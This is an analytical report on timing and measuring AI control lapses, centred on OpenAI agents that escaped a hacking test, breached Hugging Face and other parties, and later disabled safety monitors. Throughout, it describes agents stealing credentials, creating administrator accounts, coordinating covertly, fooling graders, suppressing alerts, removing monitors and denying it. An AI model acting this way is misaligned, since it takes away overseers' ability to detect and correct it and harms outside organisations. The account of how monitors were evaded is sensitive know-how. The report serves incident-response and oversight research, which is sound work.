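A first signal counts even if nobody understands it, and by 17 July people at OpenAI had read Hugging Face's post about an attack that OpenAI's own agents had carried out. Without the post, OpenAI had no signal for 11.5 days and then understood quickly. If the post counts as a signal, the signal delay falls to between nine and ten days and the recognition delay rises to around two. The post named no model and thousands of other organisations could have read it too, which weighs against counting it, but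 few of them were running hacking tests on their own unreleased models that week. A report of harm that could plausibly have come from an organisation's own systems should count, because the organisation can assign someone to check it.

*Attribution*, the finding that one's own system caused a known harm, deserves its own timestamp because it can come later than recognition. Hugging Face knew on 16 July that it had been harmed, but not by whom. OpenAI recognised on 19 July that its agents were out of bounds, but did not know whom they had harmed until 20 July, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. The same day, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that Hugging Face had still not publicly attributed the attack.

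Attribution took four days from Hugging Face's disclosure and about nine from the first disclosure of its data. The delay matters because only the developer can shut down the models. A victim can shut agents out of its own systems but no others, and nobody could ask OpenAI to shut the models down until they knew whose they were.

Recognition doesn't always come before attribution, because a developer may first learn of a lapse from an outsider who has already traced it. Reuters also reported, in a story carried by The Straits Times, that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. Some lapses of this kind surface only months later, and others presumably never surface.

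### The disputed press account

Before OpenAI published its chronology, most of what the public knew about its detection time came from anonymous sources. In late July, Reuters reported that OpenAI had realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days* summarises the rest of the account. The agent first tried to escape around 9 July, and the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. Employees found evidence of the escape in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and the two companies first communicated about the incident around 20 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

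At the time there was no way to judge the objection. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, listed the moment when OpenAI realised its responsibility among the facts still missing on 29 July. OpenAI's August report supports the central claim. OpenAI had no internal alert until 19 July and made the connection on 20 July. Two details differ. OpenAI dates the agents' internet access to 8 July, a day before the reported escape attempt, and its first message to Hugging Face to 17 July. That message concerned OpenAI's own data, so Reuters' sources may not have counted it as contact about the cause.

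Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, relayed Reuters' claim that the agent had been free for a week before OpenAI noticed. OpenAI's own timestamps put the gap at eleven and a half days. OpenAI may have had other inaccuracies in mind when it disputed the account, but the account, if anything, understated the detection time.

### The victim's clock

Hugging Face measured from a different event, the moment agents first affected its systems. Its detection time excludes the earlier period when the agents were loose inside OpenAI or on the open internet.

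The obvious onset is 04:38 on 11 July, when one of the company's machines disclosed internal data. The last action in the company's reconstruction came at 14:14 on 13 July, after its staff had cut network access. That gives an exposure time of 2 days and 10 hours, which fits the company's description, reposted by skybrian, of "roughly two and a half days inside our infrastructure". Counting from 16:07 on 11 July, when agents ran their first command on its machines, would give less than two days.

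The split of that time between detection and containment is not public, but it can be estimated. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test*, a security vendor's analysis, points out that Hugging Face does not state when its alert fired. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If its week begins on Monday, it recognised the intrusion on 13 July, before 14:14. Detection time was then between 43 and 58 hours, and containment time was no more than about 14 hours.

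| | Hugging Face | OpenAI, second episode |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11 July, 04:38 | 8 July, 00:06 |
| First signal | not public | 19 July, 12:03 (or by 17 July, from Hugging Face's post) |
| Recognition | 13 July, before 14:14 (estimate) | 19 July, between 12:03 and 17:37 |
| Detection time | 43 to 58 hours | 11.5 to 11.7 days |
| Attribution | 20 July | 20 July |

Hugging Face shut the agents out almost six days before OpenAI's first alert. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a company's security tools are meant to find intruders in its production systems, whereas OpenAI's agents were supposed to be attempting hacks somewhere. But it does show that a single detection time for "the incident" would be meaningless, since an article could accurately report either two days or twelve.

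Hugging Face also seems to have lost time between signal and recognition. Anzenna, which quotes the company's reconstruction more fully than noze's summary does, reports that AI-based software combined the warnings into "a coherent attack signal" but failed to raise the alert's priority, so it never paged the on-call staff. This account fits the company's response better than a failure to connect the warnings would. The intrusion had begun on a Saturday, and by 16 July the company had changed its alerting so that a serious signal would page someone within minutes "any day of the week".

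There may have been earlier signals too. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* says that Hugging Face's defences blocked numerous attempts over several days and that nobody reacted. Security software often logs blocked attempts as routine information, which is reasonable because the defence worked. "Several days" is hard to reconcile with Anzenna's statement that the agents had not touched Hugging Face before 11 July. But that statement is too strong, because OpenAI reports that on 10 July an agent confirmed that stolen tokens gave it write access to the platform. Whatever the exact dates, blocked attempts show why events are worth logging under the attempt rule even if the official clock starts at the first success.

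Hugging Face attributes the difficulty to volume. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, the company says it had to connect thousands of faint signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes, and that the successful route was hidden among the failures. Failed attempts produce signals that help the defender, but when there are this many, they also obscure the signals that matter.

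### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended *chain-of-thought monitoring* to its training runs and tests, using one AI system to read another's written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. It claims that the current system would have caught the initial relevant activity and paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

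The claim is plausible because OpenAI found that the models' reasoning was highly explicit, even about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders, and that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Before July, however, this kind of monitoring had focused on internal coding work rather than research runs. The agents' reasoning was therefore available, and the main gap was that no monitor was checking it.

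The claim is also more modest than it sounds. If the breach was the disclosure at 04:38 on 11 July, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had got online at 00:06 on 8 July, so signal delay could still have been as long as 52 hours, though that would be a large improvement on 11.5 days. The agents took over a Modal customer's application as their outside base on 9 July, so the page might have protected Hugging Face but come too late for that customer, the first outside victim. OpenAI doesn't specify what the "initial relevant activity" was or when the hypothetical page would have been sent, either of which would settle this.

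A bigger problem is that OpenAI tested the system on the same incident that had prompted it to improve the system. OpenAI says it used hindsight to get better at finding this type of behaviour in its retrospective reviews of millions of agent runs. It doesn't say how many of those improvements went into the monitor now in use, though presumably some did. A detector adjusted after an incident should be expected to catch that incident, so an informative test would use different lapses that nobody consulted while building the detector.

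OpenAI also reports no false-alarm rate, which makes the claim hard to interpret, because a monitor that paged staff about every run would have caught the July agents immediately. Suppose a monitor reads a million runs a month and wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would receive 1,000 false alarms a month, or about 33 a day, and after a few weeks they would probably treat a real alarm much as Knight's staff treated their e-mails. OpenAI makes a similar claim about its auto-review tool, a model that checks risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the tool would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs tested, but OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions it would have flagged.

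OpenAI's responders received a page on 27 June and advised that the run could continue. A page on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the people who received it had decided differently.

OpenAI's new procedures address that decision. The most severe alerts page staff around the clock, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof that seems to have applied in June, and it may matter more than the monitor. It also makes the missing false-alarm rate more important, since every alert that staff can't dismiss in half an hour now interrupts research. A separate 30-minute goal for notification starts when the monitor surfaces the activity, so it doesn't limit how long an agent can misbehave before the monitor detects it.

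### Indicators proposed in advance

The hindsight problem would be smaller if the warning signs had been written down before these events, and to some extent they had been. In February 2026, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposed a set of warning indicators. The approach comes from intelligence agencies, which decide in advance what an approaching threat would look like and then watch for it. In this scheme, an *indicator* is a behaviour that would in theory signal a coming loss of control, and an *indication* is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred.

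They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend), and drift in a model's behaviour over time. Unauthorised resource acquisition, which they define to include gaining elevated permissions and accessing restricted interfaces, fairly describes what OpenAI's agents did on 26 June. Manipulation includes coordination with other AI systems that circumvents human control, which comes close to describing the message board. Deception fits less well, because they define it as creating false beliefs in humans, and OpenAI found that its models were mostly trying to fool automatic graders.

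So at least two of the seven indicators had appeared by the end of June, and staff had observed one of them, the coordination, in late May. The list might still not have shortened detection time, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed it to track risk across the industry, and its indicators are categories of behaviour. To use them on live systems, a team would have to translate each one into specific log events, with a threshold and a required response.

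Their warning levels, which run from 0 to 5, would probably have been falsely reassuring in May. Level 1 covers indications seen only in research environments or controlled tests, and the higher levels mostly depend on incidents in deployed products. The team that saw the message board was looking at a research environment, so it would have assigned Level 1, one step above normal operation. Level 4 applies when three or more indicators converge in a single case or when measurable harm occurs, so the July attack could go from Level 1 to Level 4 without involving any deployed product. The scale was based on the assumption that problems in a research environment stay there, which was natural in February 2026 but turned out to be wrong.

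A list like this could be more useful for shortening recognition delay. The responders of 27 June already had the facts, but they seem to have lacked an agreed standard for judging them serious. OpenAI is now writing such a standard. Its planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and circumvention of other organisations' security controls, each tied to a severity level and a response.

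## Containment time: from recognition to the end of unauthorised action

Containment time starts at recognition and ends when the AI system can no longer take unauthorised actions. Responders can't observe that end point directly. They know when they stopped a run or deleted an account, and may log that step as the end of the lapse even if the agents still had other ways to act. In the July case, OpenAI's containment time could be five and a half hours, thirteen hours or ten days, depending on which step is treated as the end.

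### A test for containment

Containment is complete when no running copy of the system can still act outside its limits, and no remaining credential, account or stored artefact would let it do so. A stored artefact is anything useful that agents have left where they or other agents can find it, such as a script or a copied key.

Other agents can continue unauthorised action after the first ones stop. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model again became administrators of the package server. According to OpenAI, they relied on key material that earlier agents had left behind. If OpenAI had shut down every copy of the research model the day before, that key material would still have been there.

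The test should cover only the copies still running, the access that agents gained, the things they left behind and the routes they have already used. A flaw that no agent has yet used is a problem for prevention. If unknown flaws counted, no organisation could ever declare a lapse contained, because a capable agent may find a flaw that nobody knows about.

The first stopping action may not contain a lapse, because an administrator account created by a run still works after the run is stopped. Recovery is separate from containment and concerns repairing the damage. An organisation can contain a lapse on Monday and restore the deleted data on Friday. Rebuilding a server may do both, so the log should record separately when the rebuild cut off the agents and when normal service returned.

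Some lapses stop because the agent finishes its task or gives up. On 19 July, an agent solved its assigned hacking task at 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. If all the runs had ended by themselves at that point, the logs would have shown the activity stopping even though no one had stopped it. The right entry for such a case is "ended without intervention", and containment time continues until someone removes any access the agent left behind.

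### The July shutdown, measured five ways

OpenAI dates its steps from the alert at 12:03 on 19 July to the shutdown of the last known checkpoint ten days later.

| Step | Date and time (UTC) | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping the test runs | 19 July, 17:37 | 5 h 34 min |
| Responders delete an administrator account that an agent created on 19 July | 20 July, 00:55 | 12 h 52 min |
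| OpenAI blocks the test and cuts research workloads off from outside networks | 20 July | 12 to 36 hours |
| OpenAI has reports that all workloads on the model family are shut down | 23 July | about 4 days |
| OpenAI shuts down a remaining checkpoint | 29 July | about 10 days |

These intervals start at the alert because OpenAI hasn't published the time of recognition. Recognition must have come between the alert and the first stop, so the intervals are upper limits on containment time. The uncertainty matters most for the shortest interval. If responders understood the problem at 17:30, they began stopping the runs seven minutes later. The time to the account's deletion could be from 7 h 18 min to 12 h 52 min, and the ten-day figure hardly changes. An alert also has a machine timestamp, which doesn't depend on anyone's memory of when they understood the problem.

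The time of the first stop is slightly uncertain. OpenAI's table lists a deletion of agent-made resources at 17:11, but it is unclear from the table whether agents or responders deleted them. If responders did, that deletion was the first stopping action, which moves the first stop 26 minutes earlier.

Neither the first stop nor the account's deletion passes the containment test. At 17:37, responders had only begun to stop the runs. The account deleted at 00:55 was one of many, and in the first hours of 20 July responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made. Removing those accounts would not have been enough either, because agents also had a stolen key that let them issue themselves new administrator credentials at any time.

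The network cut-off later on 20 July is a better candidate. OpenAI blocked research workloads from using the package server, which made the stolen key much less useful, and at first denied them all outbound access. If the block covered every copy of the model, containment took between 12 and 36 hours, and the checkpoint that ran until 29 July couldn't do anything forbidden after the cut-off. If that checkpoint ran somewhere the block didn't reach, containment took about ten days. OpenAI reports that the checkpoint had little traffic, but not whether the block covered it.

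During the delay between the alert and the first stop, agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys. They also took control of the machine beneath the package server, created the administrator account and took over parts of the test environment that other agents were using. Some of the keys belonged to OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used those keys, but responders who want to verify containment shouldn't rely only on a tool whose keys the agents have read. OpenAI also doesn't say when it had replaced all the stolen keys, so 29 July is only the last dated step, and containment may have finished later.

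### Relapse

The first episode seemed to end when a rebuilt server came online, 5 h 26 min after responders opened an incident on 5 July. But agents were back on the internet on 8 July, 46 h 50 min after the server came online.

That interval makes the repair look more durable than it was. OpenAI didn't resume its cybersecurity tests until 7 July, so the agents in those tests needed at most about 24 hours of running time to get out again. Because a repair can't fail while the agents are switched off, time to relapse should exclude those periods, or at least be reported with the number of hours the agents ran.

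When agents breach controls again after apparent containment, whether to count one lapse or two should depend on what made the new breach possible. If agents got out using something left over from the old breach, such as a surviving account or key, containment had never happened, so it is one lapse and the clock runs from the original onset. If responders had removed the leftovers and closed the known routes, and agents then found another route, it is a second lapse, which the log should mark as a relapse and link to the first. Counting any repeat within a fixed window, such as 30 days, as the same lapse would be simpler, but the length of the window would be arbitrary.

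Under this rule, a second lapse began on 8 July, because the agents used a weakness that OpenAI hadn't known about. The return to administrator access on 19 July was part of that lapse because it depended on leftover key material, even though a different model was involved.

Closing the routes did not remove the model's tendency to use improvised channels, which its training had rewarded. That is a good reason not to restart a model after only repairing a server. But if the model counted as a leftover when measuring containment time, almost every lapse would stay open until the developer retired or retrained the model, and the figures would no longer measure how fast anyone responded.

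Counting a relapse as a separate lapse has little effect on total exposure. Counted as one lapse, the incident lasted about 54 days, from the agents' first internet access through the server on 26 May to the first stop on 19 July. Counted as two, the lapses lasted about 40 and 12 days, or 52 in total. But the average per lapse drops from 54 days to 26, so an organisation that reports averages has an incentive to count relapses separately.

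### The 30-minute targets

OpenAI first announced its two 30-minute targets on 18 August. One is for notifying staff, and the other is for pausing whatever they can't clear. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause rule as covering any alert about concerning activity.

The version OpenAI published later that month is narrower. Its pause rule applies when the system pages staff, which happens for the most severe alerts, and staff are "expected" to pause. Fortune may have left out the restriction. Either way, a lapse that OpenAI doesn't rate as severe has no published deadline for a pause.

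If both targets are met, a severe alert that staff can't dismiss leads to a pause within an hour of the monitor surfacing the activity. On 19 July, that would have meant a pause by 13:03. The earliest gain OpenAI lists between the alert and the first stop came at 14:43, so a timely pause could have prevented all the gains listed in that period. This assumes someone would have rated the alert as severe and known what to pause. OpenAI connected the alert to its hacking test only after some investigation. It is now building tools to find and halt tests by type of workload, agent or task. It is also building infrastructure to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Without tools like these, staff could decide to pause in time but then spend hours finding the right runs.

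Pausing an agent is also only the first step in containment, because any credentials it has stolen remain valid and another agent may be able to use them. OpenAI has set no comparable target for revoking access or for checking that a shutdown worked, which were the steps that took longest in July.

Under the pause rule, staff who pause a run because they can't rule out a lapse act before recognising one. If the pause contains the lapse, containment time, measured from recognition, is negative. That is a good outcome, but negative values would make an average hard to interpret. The time from first signal to containment should be published alongside containment time, because it avoids this problem and disputes about when someone recognised the lapse.

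### The lapse of 20 September

About a month after OpenAI announced the targets, another agent got online. This was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since the August measures, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. The agent was in a training run and had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. The agent found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot.

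TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The run didn't stop automatically, and it continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 15 minutes count from the agent's first successful contact with the chatbot, about 2 h 48 min passed between that contact and the stop, nearly all of it after the alert.

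Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that staff expected an automatic stop, and that its failure caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Automating a shutdown creates this hazard because staff who expect the run to stop automatically have less reason to stop it themselves. Containment may therefore take longer when an automatic shutdown fails without warning than when the shutdown was always manual. One remedy is to make the person who acknowledges the alert responsible for confirming that the run has ended.

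It is unclear how much of the two and a half hours was containment time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports that the reviewer acknowledged the alert on Slack, which shows that they saw it but not that they understood it. If the reviewer understood at once, nearly all of the delay was containment time, but if the confusion was about what the agent had done, some of it was recognition delay. OpenAI's explanation suggests doubt about whether to stop, which points towards containment time. If the alert was severe enough for the pause rule to apply, the response missed the 30-minute deadline by about two hours.

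Containment in September was still faster than in July, when 5 h 34 min passed between the alert and the first stop. One lapse before the August changes and one after can't establish a trend, and the September lapse was much simpler, with a single affected run and no sign of the agent taking over servers. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, contained unauthorised activity by an OpenAI model on 28 July within roughly an hour of detecting it. The institute stopped the related tests and isolated the machines involved, but it had far less to search than OpenAI did in July.

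Stopping the run on 20 September removed that agent's access, but other agents could have used the same gap in the network restrictions. OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, and by 25 September it had paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The published accounts don't include the times when OpenAI added the blocks. If other runs had the same gap, as the breadth of the pause suggests, containment came at some point between 20 and 25 September rather than after two and a half hours. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had already correctly penalised this behaviour.

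Kahn adds that there may have been another episode that weekend. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI hadn't responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### When agents weaken the monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two lapses in which agents doing ordinary programming work had weakened their own monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* dates them to 3 and 6 October. On 3 October, an agent that a researcher had told not to post messages in Slack used this instruction to justify suppressing safety alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them. On 6 October, an agent moving a program to a new setup removed the monitor and later denied doing so.

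OpenAI rated neither lapse at its highest severity, the only level that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). Neither article gives a response time. No outside system was affected, so the ratings are defensible if OpenAI judges severity by damage. But if the goal is a fast response, tampering with a monitor deserves a high rating even when nothing else has gone wrong, because an agent that silences alerts can delay the response to whatever happens next.

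These lapses also show that stopping the agent isn't enough, because the altered software stays unmonitored after the agent's session ends. Help Net Security reports several further cases in which a monitored agent started a new deployment with monitoring turned off. Ending the agent's run would have left that deployment running, so containment requires finding it and either restoring the monitor or shutting it down. OpenAI has since instructed its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to terminate workloads that lack an adequate case for how they are monitored.

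OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the human response and four automated layers of monitoring, which range from probes that read a model's internal activity to an automated investigation. Extra layers can filter out false alarms but may also take time. The 30-minute notification target will be less meaningful if OpenAI starts the clock only after a case has passed through several of them.

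### Speed and mistaken shutdowns

A team could score well on containment time by shutting everything down at the first odd signal. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured this kind of overreaction in AI models acting as security responders. Each model had 15 steps to investigate a simulated break-in, in which the attacker kept advancing unless contained. The model could read logs, alerts and e-mails, some containing text planted to mislead it. It could also isolate machines, block web domains or reset user accounts.

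Barnes tested four models on 40 episodes each. The models were current in early 2026, but newer ones have since overtaken them. The table converts the published rates into numbers of episodes.

| Model | Average step of first containment action | Episodes with any containment action | Episodes with a mistaken action | Mistaken, as a share of episodes with action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
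| Gemini 3 | 8.6 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.0 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless. Barnes concludes that they could detect threats but lacked restraint. In Barnes's comparison, GPT-5.2 acted early and made mistakes in 82.5 per cent of episodes, while Sonnet 4.5 waited and made mistakes in 45 per cent.

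That comparison overstates the benefit of waiting. Sonnet took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes, so it couldn't have isolated the wrong machine in those. Among the episodes in which the models acted, the gap shrinks to 83 per cent against 72, which could easily be chance with so few episodes. The ratio of mistaken to correct actions also ranged only from 0.42 to 0.44 across the four models. The results are good evidence that these models took containment action too readily, but weak evidence that more time would have made them much more accurate.

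The scoring in OpenSec also favours caution. Barnes penalises mistaken containment because isolating the wrong server can take a business offline, and a model that wasn't penalised for errors would learn to shut down everything. A model that fails to contain the attack only misses the reward for correct actions. Barnes deliberately left out a further penalty as a first stage of training, but this means we can't use the scores to judge how fast a responder ought to act.

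Whether to pause on an unconfirmed alert depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. If *p* is the probability that an alert is real, *D* the harm that an immediate pause would prevent and *C* the harm that a needless pause would cause, pausing is worthwhile when *p* × *D* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *C*. If one severe alert in 20 is real, *D* has to be more than 19 times *C*. A developer can often restart a training run from a saved checkpoint, so *C* may be a few hours of idle computers, and OpenAI's rule of pausing when in doubt makes sense. *C* may be much larger for a deployer whose agent handles a hospital's appointments. That deployer could do better by removing the agent's riskiest permissions first and keeping the rest of the service running.

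For the same reason, a containment time means little without the number of mistaken shutdowns made under the same procedure. A team that halves its containment time but doubles its mistaken shutdowns may have improved, or it may just be shutting systems down on weaker evidence.

### Response times in seconds

Automated responses within an agent's own working loop can be far quicker. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks each step after an agent takes it, using rules a developer writes in ordinary language, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent finds that its last step broke a rule, it follows written instructions to undo the harm, ends the task and drafts a new rule to block similar plans.

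They tested it on GPT-5 agents that write code, handle objects in a simulated home or use a web browser.

| Type of agent | Check: rule triggered to incident identified | Response: containing and repairing | Writing a preventive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Simulated home | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

Xiao and colleagues warn that these figures aren't directly comparable with dwell time or mean time to contain. Organisations report those measures for whole incidents or breaches, which often last days to months, whereas AIR's times cover the handling of a single step. The intervals also start and end at different points. AIR's check begins only when a rule is triggered, so it leaves out any lapse that no rule covers. Its response time includes both containment and recovery, which this report's timeline separates.

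A quick response may also come too late to undo the harm. Xiao and colleagues treated repair as inapplicable in 18 of the 25 risk categories for coding agents because the harm was irreversible. By the time the check began, the agent had already deleted the file or posted it online.

AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, a much better result than the models' in OpenSec. The test was easier, though, because Xiao and colleagues had written the rules from the descriptions of risks in the test sets, and the browser agent failed 27 of its 35 harmless tasks for unrelated reasons. The checks also made harmless tasks take about 40 per cent longer.

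The more basic limitation is that AIR relies on the agent to judge its own last step and carry out the repair. This can work when the agent has made an honest mistake, but it offers much less protection against agents like those of October, which decided to switch off a monitor and then misled the people they were working for. Xiao and colleagues suggest referring low-confidence cases to a person or a separate checker, but this would miss cases where the agent is confident but wrong.

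## Blast radius: what the system reached and what it could have reached

Blast radius is what a control lapse actually affected, and investigators work it out from logs after the event. An agent that spends an hour filling a scratch folder has a much smaller blast radius than one that spends an hour copying customer records, even though their exposure times are the same. Anyone with a map of the organisation's permissions can also estimate reachable scope, which is what a lapse could affect, before one happens.

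### Reachable scope as a graph

The map is a graph in which each system is a node. An arrow runs from system A to system B if whoever controls A can also get into B, whether through a permission, a stored password or an open network connection. For an agent that starts at node *s*, reachable scope is

*R*(*s*) = all other nodes *v* for which some chain of arrows leads from *s* to *v*.

Suppose a company gives a coding agent a workspace on a network with four other systems:

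| From | To | Why the arrow exists |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Ticket system | The agent may read and answer tickets |
| Workspace | Code repository | The agent may edit code |
| Code repository | Release server | The server automatically runs new code from the repository |
| Release server | Customer database | The server holds the database password |

The agent has permission to use two systems, but its reachable scope is four systems, because code it writes can make the release server open the database. If it edits one forbidden file in the repository and somebody stops it there, the blast radius is one system, but the reachable scope is still four.

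The company could shrink the reachable scope by having a person approve every release. The agent could then no longer get from the repository to the release server by itself, so it could reach only the ticket system and the repository. But if a colleague once pasted the database password into a ticket, the agent could still reach the database without going through the approval step. Each credential the agent steals during a lapse can also add an arrow to the graph, so responders need to redraw the graph with everything the agent picked up.

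A map of what a system can reach shows only the known routes. OpenAI's restricted sandboxes had no intended route to the internet, yet agents found one through a flaw nobody knew about. The reachable scope computed from a map is therefore a lower bound, and a lapse that affects a system outside that scope shows that the map was wrong.

Dividing blast radius by reachable scope is a poor way to compare organisations because looser permissions produce a better score. In the example, one of four reachable systems was affected, which gives 25 per cent. With the approval step in place and no password in the tickets, only two systems would have been reachable, and the same forbidden edit would score 50 per cent even though the harm is identical and the company is safer.

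### One name for several quantities

Published figures for "blast radius" often measure something other than what a system reached or could have reached. OpenSec, the benchmark that tests AI models as security responders, uses the term for the ratio of mistaken to correct containment actions, which describes harm done by the responder. If a model does nothing while an attacker takes over every machine, the episode adds nothing to this measure.

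The animated replay that accompanies Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) shows "blast radius" as a status label. It starts at "sandbox", with a note that the activity is still confined to a third party's sandbox. The label is quick to read, but it names only an area, so it would be the same whether the agents had affected one machine there or forty.

### A list of counts

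Blast radius is easier to use as a list than as a single number. The list proposed here has eight entries:

- *Systems* on which the agents ran commands, changed something or gained control.
- *Credentials* that they obtained or created, with a separate count of those they used.
- *Data read* without authorisation.
- *Data changed or copied out*.
- *Outside organisations* whose systems, accounts or data the lapse affected.
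- *People* whose accounts or information it affected.
- *Agents involved*.
- *Effects that nobody can undo*.

Each entry requires different work. Engineers rebuild systems, security staff replace credentials, and lawyers decide whom to notify about data. The number of agents describes the source of the harm more than its extent, but responders need it to know how many runs they have to find. Credentials should be listed separately because they determine what happens next. In the July attack, exposed service credentials "did the heavy lifting" once agents could run commands, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*.

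There is a good case for a single severity score. On-call staff have to rank alerts quickly and can't weigh eight counts against each other. A regulator that requires reports of serious incidents needs a threshold, and a board wants to know whether this year was worse than last. OpenAI's plan for handling misalignment ties each escalation to a severity level.

A score depends on how systems and credentials are weighted, and there is no agreed source for the weights. For example, one lapse might affect 40 systems and 10 credentials, and another 2 systems and 900 credentials. If a credential counts for a tenth of a system, the scores are 41 and 92, and the second lapse looks more than twice as bad. If a credential counts for a fiftieth, the scores are about 40 and 20, and the order reverses. Both weights are defensible, because a credential may give access to everything or to nothing of value.

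A severity level is still useful for deciding whom to alert, and an organisation can base it on the worst single entry rather than a total. The list should be the permanent record, because anyone who disagrees with a score needs the list to recalculate it.

### The counts for July

The table covers the lapse that began on 8 July. The Hugging Face column includes its customers' accounts and data.

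| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Other third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 41 workers; full control of at least one machine; administrator access to at least one cluster | Package server and the machine beneath it; one cluster; full total not published | One Modal customer's application; one user account at "Organization 1" |
| Credentials | 14 users' login tokens; production credentials of many kinds, total not published | 956 secrets read; 22 administrator accounts created | At least one exposed login |
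| Data read | Five customer datasets; one internal database; some search records | Total not published; no customer data | Not published |
| Data changed or copied out | Four private code repositories and at least two private files copied; one private repository modified | One signing key copied out; one trusted software image replaced | Agents' own files added to the Organization 1 account |
| People | Not published | None reported | Not published |
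| Cannot be undone | Some private data was left in public view | None reported | Not published |

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents were on the message board over the whole lapse, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the same set of tests, so most took no part in the attack.

The agents reached at least three outside organisations: Hugging Face, the Modal customer and the account holder at Organization 1, which is OpenAI's pseudonym for a platform that stores software. SOC Prime, a security vendor, gives the number of services on which agents abused exposed credentials as four in the title of its analysis, *Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI also reports that agents used exposed credentials to query other companies' services, but does not say how many companies. The agents also passed messages through ordinary public services,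 including more than a hundred single-use addresses at one of them, according to noze. Those services worked as designed, so they belong in a separate count of services that agents used but did not breach.

Many of the figures for Hugging Face, including the 41 workers and the four repositories, come from OpenAI. noze's summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction lists eleven nodes. These numbers can both be right, because a node is a machine and can run several workers. The accounts conflict more directly over Hugging Face's source code. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge a change, but that the request was closed and its branch deleted before anything reached production. The accounts may differ because Hugging Face's review covered only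 what remained after the deletion.

No independent investigator has published a check of these counts. The extent of the compromise was outside the remit of Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings but doesn't specify which ones.

Any of the numbers can mislead when reported alone. The best example is the figure of five datasets, which by itself suggests a much smaller event. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*, the only customer content that agents accessed was the challenge solutions in those datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the figure covers only customer content, and that the intrusion also reached production clusters, secrets and source code.

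The counts should also be dated, because early counts are usually too low. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew of "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers. The number of datasets came eleven days later, and OpenAI's figures for workers and repositories came in August. Comparing one company's first statement with another's final report would favour the company with the earlier count.

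### What the agents could have reached

The reachable scope in July was far larger than the blast radius. Agents at Hugging Face listed about 54 clusters (groups of machines managed together), and noze reports that they could reach 181 devices on the company's internal network. Neither number counts toward the blast radius, because listing the clusters doesn't show that the agents could enter all of them, and connecting to a device doesn't mean controlling it. The numbers do give some indication of how much further the attack might have gone.

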